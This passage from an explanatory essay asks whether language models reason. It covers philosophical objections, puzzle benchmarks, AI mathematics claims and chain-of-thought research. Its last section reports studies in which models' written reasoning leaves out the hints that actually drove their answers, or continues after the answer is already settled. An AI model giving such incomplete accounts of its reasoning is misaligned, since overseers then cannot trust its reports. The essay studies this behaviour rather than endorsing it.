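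Developers have since found that neural networks gain a great deal of background knowledge from training on trillions of words of text, though not in the way a child does. This undermines Dreyfus's premise about facts and rules. The rules a computer follows when it runs a neural network are for multiplying and adding numbers, and nobody has to write one about Inuit speakers and buildings. Dreyfus later accepted that his original objection does not apply to neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without bodies and needs like ours. He was largely right about the AI of his time, whose developers tried to write everything down, but his argument does not extend to machines that learn.

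### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 argument allows that a machine may behave perfectly. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rulebook prescribes, and passes it back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. Yet Searle understands no Chinese, and he does everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

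According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the process he is carrying out lacks understanding. A man with enough patience could work through a chess program's instructions by hand, as pure arithmetic, and beat a grandmaster without knowing that he was playing chess. The process would be very good at chess even though the man had no skill at it.

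In the robot reply, the program runs in a robot with cameras and arms, so that it can connect its symbols with things. Searle answered that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some of them came from a camera. He was again assuming that any understanding would have to be in the man, which the systems reply disputes.

Searle's argument rests on an intuition about understanding, which is different from reasoning. If someone passes in the Chinese for "It rained" and "If it rained, the streets are wet", the rulebook can lead Searle to write the Chinese for "The streets are wet". On the calculation view, this is reasoning whether or not he understands the sentences. On Boghossian's view, it isn't, because the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Searle also often said that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated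 calculation gives a real sum, and Kempt and Lavie hold that reasoning is like calculation in this respect.

### Parrots and appearances

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021. Millière and Buckner note that the original concern was mainly about meaning, though people often use the phrase to suggest that language models repeat what they have memorised. A model trained only on text has had no contact with rain. It is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each word leads only to other words. The argument is that if the model's words mean nothing, it can't be reasoning about the weather.

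Millière and Buckner set out several replies. One draws on the theory that a word refers to a thing through a chain of speakers leading back to it. People can talk about Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, because others passed the name down to them. A model's training text comes from people who have experienced rain, so its word "rain" might refer to rain in the same way. Critics answer that a speaker must also intend to use the word as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Another reply is that many words, such as "justice", get their meaning from their relations to other words, and text provides plenty of evidence about those relations. A third is that later training rewards factual accuracy, and so may give some of the model's internal states the function of tracking the world.

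None of these replies is conclusive, but neither is the original argument, which relies on a disputed theory of meaning to conclude that a model trained on text means nothing by its output. Kempt and Lavie think that the parrot metaphor suited early language models but no longer suits reasoning models, which, unlike parrots, gain information from their own output.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a more specific case. They consider abduction, which is inference from an effect to its likely cause. A man who comes home to a wet lawn might conclude that it rained. He could be wrong, since a sprinkler would also explain the wet grass. Statisticians can put numbers on such an inference with Bayes' theorem:

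P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, multiplied by the probability of the hypothesis beforehand. Suppose the lawn is wet. The chance of rain was 0.3 and the chance that someone ran the sprinkler was 0.1, the two could not both happen, and either would certainly have wet the lawn. Then rain is three times as likely as the sprinkler to be the cause.

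Floridi and colleagues argue that a language model does not perform abduction. It estimates which words are likely to come next. Since people write explanations, the likely next words often form one, so the output looks like abduction. But the model, they say, generates a hypothesis without ever testing it against reality.

Randomness can't disqualify the model from reasoning, because Floridi and colleagues say that probabilistic programs can in effect infer the best explanation of a patient's symptoms. The lack of testing can't disqualify it either, since a detective who has only the case file can't test her theory but is still reasoning. They acknowledge that other systems can supply the missing checks, and say that this only proves their point. It does prove their point about the model on its own, but an AI agent that runs an experiment and reads the result is doing more than generating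 hypotheses. Their remaining argument is that the model's probabilities concern words and therefore don't concern causes.

### "It only predicts words"

Concluding from "it predicts words" that "it does nothing else" is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. A low-level description can be true and complete in its own terms without ruling out a higher-level one, and a simple training objective can produce complicated processing, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also argues.

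There is also direct evidence that training on prediction can produce more than a table of which words follow which. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip one square, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the internal board to predict moves. Later work suggested that it tracks the board with a jumble of local rules that sometimes conflict, and there is no evidence that it plays out future moves in search of a win.

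In another experiment, a network was trained on short computer programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third. The network first used shallow shortcuts but eventually learned a general method for following the chain, whatever the variables and values were. This method is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require of a logical rule.

Both networks were small and narrowly trained, so they don't show that commercial language models work this way. But they do refute the claim that a system trained to predict symbols can never contain more than word statistics. Millière and Buckner accept that some arguments from a network's design succeed. Mathematicians have proved that networks of the usual kind can't solve certain problems under certain constraints. Those results apply to a particular design, though, and changing the design or how people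 run it can lift the limit.

### The intractability proof

Ruling out a whole approach to AI would require a much more general result. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim such a result in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), where they say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve large instances.

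Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the proof. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D, where each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the subset that suits situation s, and n measures the size of the situation. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible replies are suitable, guessing works 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get larger, but not too quickly. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time either. This looks like a very low bar, which is why the result is striking.

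The proof connects the engineer's task to a problem that mathematicians know to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. According to the proof, if the engineer had an efficient method for her own task, she could apply it to these examples and see whether the resulting program beat chance. Since nobody can solve this problem efficiently, she can't have such a method.

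Guerzhoy finds the mistake in how the proof treats the source of the examples. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof shows only that no method works on every source from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. Human behaviour is a very particular source; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn from data like that and fail on data scrambled with a secret code.

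If the proof worked, one could replace "human behaviour" with "labelled photographs" and prove that no machine can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of pictures. But machines have learnt to recognise them. One could even prove that no machine can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, reports that van Rooij worded the result more carefully in a talk, saying that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical machine learning depends on such assumptions. Engineers choose designs that suit the data, as they did with the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour exactly and show that no design suits it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a repair is impossible, and he hasn't proved that human behaviour is learnable.

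Even a repaired proof would not show that machines can't reason. Van Rooij and colleagues find it useful to think of human cognition as a form of computation, so they are objecting to a way of building machines. Their theorem also concerns learning from examples of what people do, while reasoning models learn partly from automatic checks on their own attempts. And a machine might prove theorems without being human-like in any other way.

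### A neural network made of goats

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, has built a simple neural network inside the video game Age of Empires II. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, a goat standing on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. The network has two inputs, each with its own weight. Two gates each compare one input with its weight, and a third gate outputs 1 only if both pairs match. With both weights set to 1, the network outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function "and". According to de Wynter's project page, *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, he had tested a circuit for training the network but had not finished scripting it in the game.

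*If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (De Wynter, 2026) also proves that an idealised version of the game could run any program, including a language model. The people of Greater Boston could do the same by texting each other the steps of the calculation. The game or the city would give the same answers as the chatbot, but few people would credit either with fear or empathy. De Wynter infers that whether we describe a machine in such terms depends partly on how it looks to us, and that researchers need explicit criteria for measuring what they claim to find. He surveyed 315 papers and found that 57 per cent assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits.

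De Wynter says he is not arguing for or against the existence of these traits, and his example can't decide whether they exist. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) draws the opposite lesson, arguing that if a program has some mental property, it should keep that property however slowly or strangely someone runs it. The goats also seem less absurd when the property is reasoning rather than fear. If the maze ran a theorem prover and produced a valid proof after centuries, it would be odd to insist that the proof didn't count because goats had carried the symbols. De Wynter's advice about explicit criteria is sound, and it applies equally to people who deny that machines reason.

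### Limits on machines and limits on words

Some of these arguments would limit what machines can do. Machines have since done much of what Descartes, Lovelace and Dreyfus predicted they would fail at. Lucas and Penrose's argument, if sound, would mean that no machine has a mathematician's full ability, although a machine could still match everything she writes in her lifetime. If the intractability proof is sound, engineers can't produce human-like behaviour by training machines on examples, but they could still build a machine that reasons in some other way.

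Searle stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so his argument would change only what we should call the machine. De Wynter's example also holds the answers constant. The parrot argument, taken as a claim about meaning, is also about what to call the output. People who use it to predict that language models will fail on unfamiliar problems are making a separate claim, which they have to support with tests. Floridi and colleagues make both kinds of claim. Whether to call the output abduction is a question about a word, but a model's inability to check its hypotheses is a practical limit, at least until someone connects the model to instruments.

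## Do today's language models reason when they solve problems?

The parrot view predicts that language models fail on unfamiliar problems. To test this, researchers have to distinguish a model that works out an answer from one that recalls it, usually by behaviour alone.

### Telling reasoning from recall

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and that they could adapt the ones psychologists use with babies and animals. Her cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a German horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was watching for small movements people made when he should stop.

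Pfungst changed something that would not have mattered if the horse could add. Researchers can test a language model in the same way by changing the names and numbers in a problem it may have seen. Someone who can work out what six pencils cost at 40 cents each can also work out what seven cost at 30. Researchers can also make a problem bigger, since a general method that works on small cases should also work on large ones, at least until the solver runs out of time or memory.

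The most direct test is a problem whose solution nobody has published, but such problems are scarce and experts have to mark the answers. With published problems, researchers can look for signs that the model saw the answers in training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports that language models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, than on the 2024 one. Human contestants scored higher in 2025, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier. The models' training data may have included some of the 2024 answers.

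### School problems with the details changed

Several members of the same team at Apple had already tried changing the details of familiar problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question exam. They also made harder versions by adding one or two conditions to each problem, and distracting versions by adding an irrelevant remark.

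They tested 25 models. These are the scores of four of them, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 problems | Names and numbers changed | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

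Scores also varied between versions of the exam that required the same steps. Gemma2-9B's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The researchers also tried first showing the models eight worked solutions to the same problem without the irrelevant remark, but this helped only some models.

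These results support the hypothesis much better for the small models than for the large ones. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview did slightly better with two extra conditions than without them. Ivanova and colleagues also argue that the drop between the original and altered problems isn't statistically significant under a more suitable test. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions.

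The losses from irrelevant remarks are too large to explain that way. Still, o1-mini did the arithmetic about the kiwis correctly. It went wrong by treating the small size of some kiwis as relevant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect this happened because its training examples contained only relevant information. Judging what is relevant is part of reasoning well, so this was a real weakness in the models of 2024, but a model that misjudges relevance may still be reasoning.

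### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues studied the effect of making problems bigger. They chose four puzzles whose rules they could state in full and whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves this takes, then

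M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

So 3 discs take 7 moves, 8 take 255, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping them. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

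The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move.

On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs.

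Two other findings were more surprising. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

The models were also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 discs, but went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs. It nearly always solved the tower with 5 discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three actors and three agents across the river, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may not have seen many in training. If so, familiarity mattered more than difficulty, as one would expect of a system that relies partly on recall.

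### Did the models run out of room?

Critics replied within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had reached limits on the length of their answers. He estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the solution for 15 discs would take 327,670 tokens. That is five times what the models could write, so they would fail at this size however well they reasoned.

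By the same arithmetic, the objection fails for smaller towers. The solution takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 discs, which fits, and only about 2,550 with 8. The models could therefore output enough tokens at the size where they began to fail. Interconnects' newsletter essay *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) is wrong to claim that they "structurally cannot output enough tokens" to solve the puzzle at that size. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed towers of more than 12 discs from their paper.

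Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that the models stopped before they had to, and cites an answer in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long. This could explain unfinished lists but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that, with 8 discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen has a better explanation in a point about accumulating errors. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, whatever the size of the tower. Its chance of making every move correctly is then

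0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73 with 5 discs, 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08 with 8 discs, and 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.00003 with 10 discs

On a graph this would look like a collapse, although the model is equally good at every step. Shojaee and colleagues replied with an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling at random, and it still collapsed at 8 discs. But this removes only the randomness of sampling, and a model's most probable token can also be wrong. Claude went wrong sooner with 12 discs than with 10, which fits less well with a constant error rate.

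Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. Most succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits that he ran too few trials to be sure. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs probably appear in the training data. They compare the critics to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them. They are right that a textbook program is poor evidence of reasoning. But a long list of moves isn't a very good test of reasoning either, because the hard part of the puzzle is finding the method, and the rest is following it carefully.

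The complaint about River Crossing was correct. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The original paper included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that their models had already failed with three pairs.

### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. It still began to fail at around 8 discs. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the trouble began at 4 discs. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress, which looks more like a failure to plan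 than a build-up of small mistakes.

In river-crossing puzzles, Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two, as in Apple's three-pair puzzle. It also solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle can be solved by repeating the same moves: two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

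*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that the token limit wasn't the main constraint in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. By contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a solution to the 20-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers' software asked a model for one move at a time and chose among several answers by vote. One difficult step took 18 votes. So a model can take the individual steps reliably if software keeps track of the position and catches its mistakes.

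Newer models still have this problem. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of two leading models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus, on unfamiliar problems of adjustable depth. At a depth of 127, each model solved 3 of 100 problems, and at 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. When the researchers let the models write and run code, the success rate on deep problems rose to 44 out of 50.

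Part of Apple's finding has therefore survived. Language models become unreliable when they have to carry out a long procedure exactly without tools, and a shortage of tokens doesn't explain it. The conclusion that they can't reason is much less well supported. Interconnects argues that individual failures can't prove that an ability is absent. A person who loses track halfway through 1,023 moves may still have worked out how to solve the puzzle.

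### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematicians also make mistakes in long calculations, and their work depends more on finding arguments than on calculating without mistakes. Language models have improved very quickly at finding arguments since Apple's paper appeared.

In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was enough for an unofficial gold medal. The contest sets new problems every year, so the models can't simply have looked up the answers. According to Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could not verify the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used or whether people had helped. Five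 models already on the market, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, took a parallel test and produced no completely correct solutions.

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a stricter test called First Proof. They took ten problems from their own research, kept the solutions encrypted, and gave everyone a week. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the organisers tried systems such as GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, which confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI entered a newer model and at first believed six of its proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI's staff had also worked with human experts during the week, although the rules required every mathematical idea to come from the AI.

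These tests used problems that someone had already solved, even if the solution was secret, but models have since begun to solve open problems. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a question about sets of whole numbers that had been open for 60 years. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that the main logical breakthrough came from the AI and that leading mathematicians verified it. According to Quanta Magazine, the OpenAI model that solved the better-known problem in May 2026 was a general-purpose model, not one built for mathematics.

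On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and the company spent another 17 formalising and verifying it. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule.

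A computer check of this kind is very reliable for checking the steps, but someone still has to make sure that the formal proof proves the right thing. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match the argument in its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

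A dispute about where the ideas came from matters more to whether the model relied on recall. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also been working on the problem. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they allege that OpenAI had access to their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing power. OpenAI denies the allegations. If they were true, the model would still have had to complete the proof, but it would deserve much less credit for finding it.

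On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one, and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Human readers must check the rest, and the papers are hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age reports that a senior colleague tried to read one and said that, as a journal editor, he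 would have rejected it outright.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's output for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. Experts have only begun to study these. OpenAI has not published the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, makes mathematical sense. Hindustan Times says a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct.

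Many of these claims could still fail, but only a few have to hold up to rule out the idea that the models are just recalling answers, because nobody can recall a proof that didn't exist. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and chose what to publish, so the 372 groups are weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. This kind of selection could make lucky guesses look like knowledge in a multiple-choice exam, but not in a long proof, where a guesser would have to get every step right.

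Language models probably recombine techniques from existing papers, as a defender of the parrot view could say, but mathematicians do this too, and choosing techniques that fit together into a valid proof is a large part of what people mean by reasoning in mathematics. The best models reason by Kempt and Lavie's standard, which is solving problems whose answers the system hasn't seen. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also want evidence from inside the system. Boghossian's taking condition is even harder to test, because a correct proof doesn't show whether its author took the premises to support the conclusion. It is a separate question whether the steps a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer.

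### Strange intelligence

Hector Zenil of King's College London thinks that most tests of AI measure how closely it resembles people. He and his colleagues published a different kind of test in *Nature Communications*, which focuses on abstraction and prediction. He connects both with compression. For example, "start with 2 and keep doubling" is much shorter than the list it describes (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on), and anyone who finds the rule can predict the next number. Zenil sees science as a search for short descriptions of this kind.

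Some newer language models did worse on Zenil's test than their predecessors, and he agreed with Nautilus's interviewer that this is evidence that companies are tuning their models to do well on human-centred tests. But he also told Nautilus that language models go beyond pattern matching and can do "some very basic abstract reasoning", and that he now finds the case for learning from data stronger than he used to. He said that the systems behind the recent proofs are no longer language models on their own, because developers have connected them to symbolic systems that work by explicit rules. If he is right, some of the credit for the mathematics belongs to the combination, though a machine would still have done the reasoning.

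Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through mechanisms unlike ours. A machine may therefore have one ability without another that always accompanies it in people, and this affects what people can infer from a test. A teacher can safely assume that a student who proves a difficult theorem can also count the words in a sentence, but the same assumption isn't safe for a language model.

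Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They argue that no one can rank all intelligent beings on a single scale, because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them against each other. An AI system can be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, even within one subject.

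Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. A change to an image too small for a person to see can make a classifier give an absurd answer. Critics take such mistakes as proof that the program has understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being that didn't, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They say that, by the same reasoning, neither a high score on an IQ test nor a proof of a famous conjecture would show that an AI system has the other abilities that go with such achievements in people.

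Their argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks failures on the Tower of Hanoi or the kiwi problem settle the question. However, it is about intelligence in general, and a failure can still be evidence against a particular ability, such as applying a rule of logic whatever the subject.

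## Do the steps a model writes down produce its answer?

We can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, but we need to know that to decide whether the author reasoned. Wright, like Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, holds that the premises must actually have led the thinker to the conclusion. A student who copies an answer from his neighbour and then fills in the working hasn't reasoned his way to it, however good the working is.

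A language model could be doing something similar. It writes its chain of thought before its answer, but the answer may not depend on what it wrote. The model might have computed its answer before writing any steps, or the extra text might help for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. The model might also take steps inside the network that never appear in the text.

### What written steps make possible

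Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. A model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. But some problems need more rounds as they get longer.

Suppose a street performer hides a ball under the first of five cups in a row, then swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3. The ball moves like this:

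1 → 2 → 5 → 5 → 3 → 1

Computer scientists call a procedure of this kind a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, here the five places, and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current one and the next input:

qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the ball's place after i swaps, and σᵢ is the i-th swap.

A transformer that has to answer immediately must process the whole list of swaps in its fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs in one layer, then combine the pairs in the next, so ten layers might in principle cover about a thousand swaps. A longer list would need more layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that, if a standard conjecture about computation is true, a transformer without written steps can't simulate some finite automata, including one that tracks swaps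 among five cups.

The task is easier for a model that can write steps. It writes 2, 5, 5, 3, 1, and for each number it needs only the next swap and the previous number, which is now part of its input. Each pass through the network does a small part of the computation, and the number of passes grows with the length of the list.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that this works for every finite automaton if the number of written tokens can grow in proportion to the length of the input, n. If the number can grow as any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Chains that grow only with the logarithm of n hardly help. Such a chain would have about ten tokens for 1,000 swaps, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where so few would make a difference. According to *On the Expressive Power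 of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if the chain's length is unlimited.

These theorems describe what a somewhat idealised network could do with the right weights, which training may not find. But they show that written steps can help produce the answer. If a model can solve long cup puzzles only when it writes the steps down, the answer must depend on information in the text. On a short puzzle, the layers may be enough by themselves, so the model may write steps it doesn't need.

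### Steps that leave out the cause

To test whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer, researchers can ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, C. If the model switches to C, the hint is the likely cause, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

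Anthropic ran hint experiments in 2025 on reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models often did not mention the hint that had driven their answers. For some types of hint, they mentioned it in as few as 25 per cent of cases. In the other cases, a reader of the chain would see an argument for C and no sign of the hint.

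It matters which text one reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives the results of a keyword search in which 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers they then gave did. (A keyword search can mistake a passing mention for an admission, so the first figure may be too high.)

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used is incomplete, but its steps may still have produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful to how the model reached its answer without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider C first and write an argument for it, and that argument might then lead it to answer C. People do this too, when a colleague's remark makes them look for reasons they wouldn't otherwise have looked for.

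Altering the steps is a more direct test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes into them. In the cup puzzle, someone could change the first 5 to a 4 and let the model continue. A model that relies on its text will write 3, 5, 5 and put the ball in the wrong place, while a model that got the answer some other way will still answer 1. How much the answer depends on the steps varies with the model, the task and the structure of the chain.

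*Lie to Me* also reports that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models in one comparison, which used only hints that tempt a model to agree with the user. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes another study that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

### Wrong steps that help

Højer cites a 2025 result by Stechly and colleagues, from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, that chains of thought can improve a model's performance on certain tasks even when their content is invalid. This suggests that the meaning of the steps isn't always what helps. One possible explanation is that every extra token gives the network another pass, which it can use for computation that doesn't appear in the text. Whatever the explanation, a better score with written steps doesn't prove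 that the model followed those steps.

The way the steps are written may also matter. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models' chains read much more like conversations. Even after controlling for length, they contained more questions followed by answers, more changes of approach and more objections, such as "Wait, that can't be right".

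To see whether this improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues tested a small model that had learnt from DeepSeek-R1 on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32, because (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. They had found a pattern of activity inside the network associated with surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern while the model wrote, its accuracy on 1,024 games rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and when they pushed it the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check results and go back to try other approaches more often.

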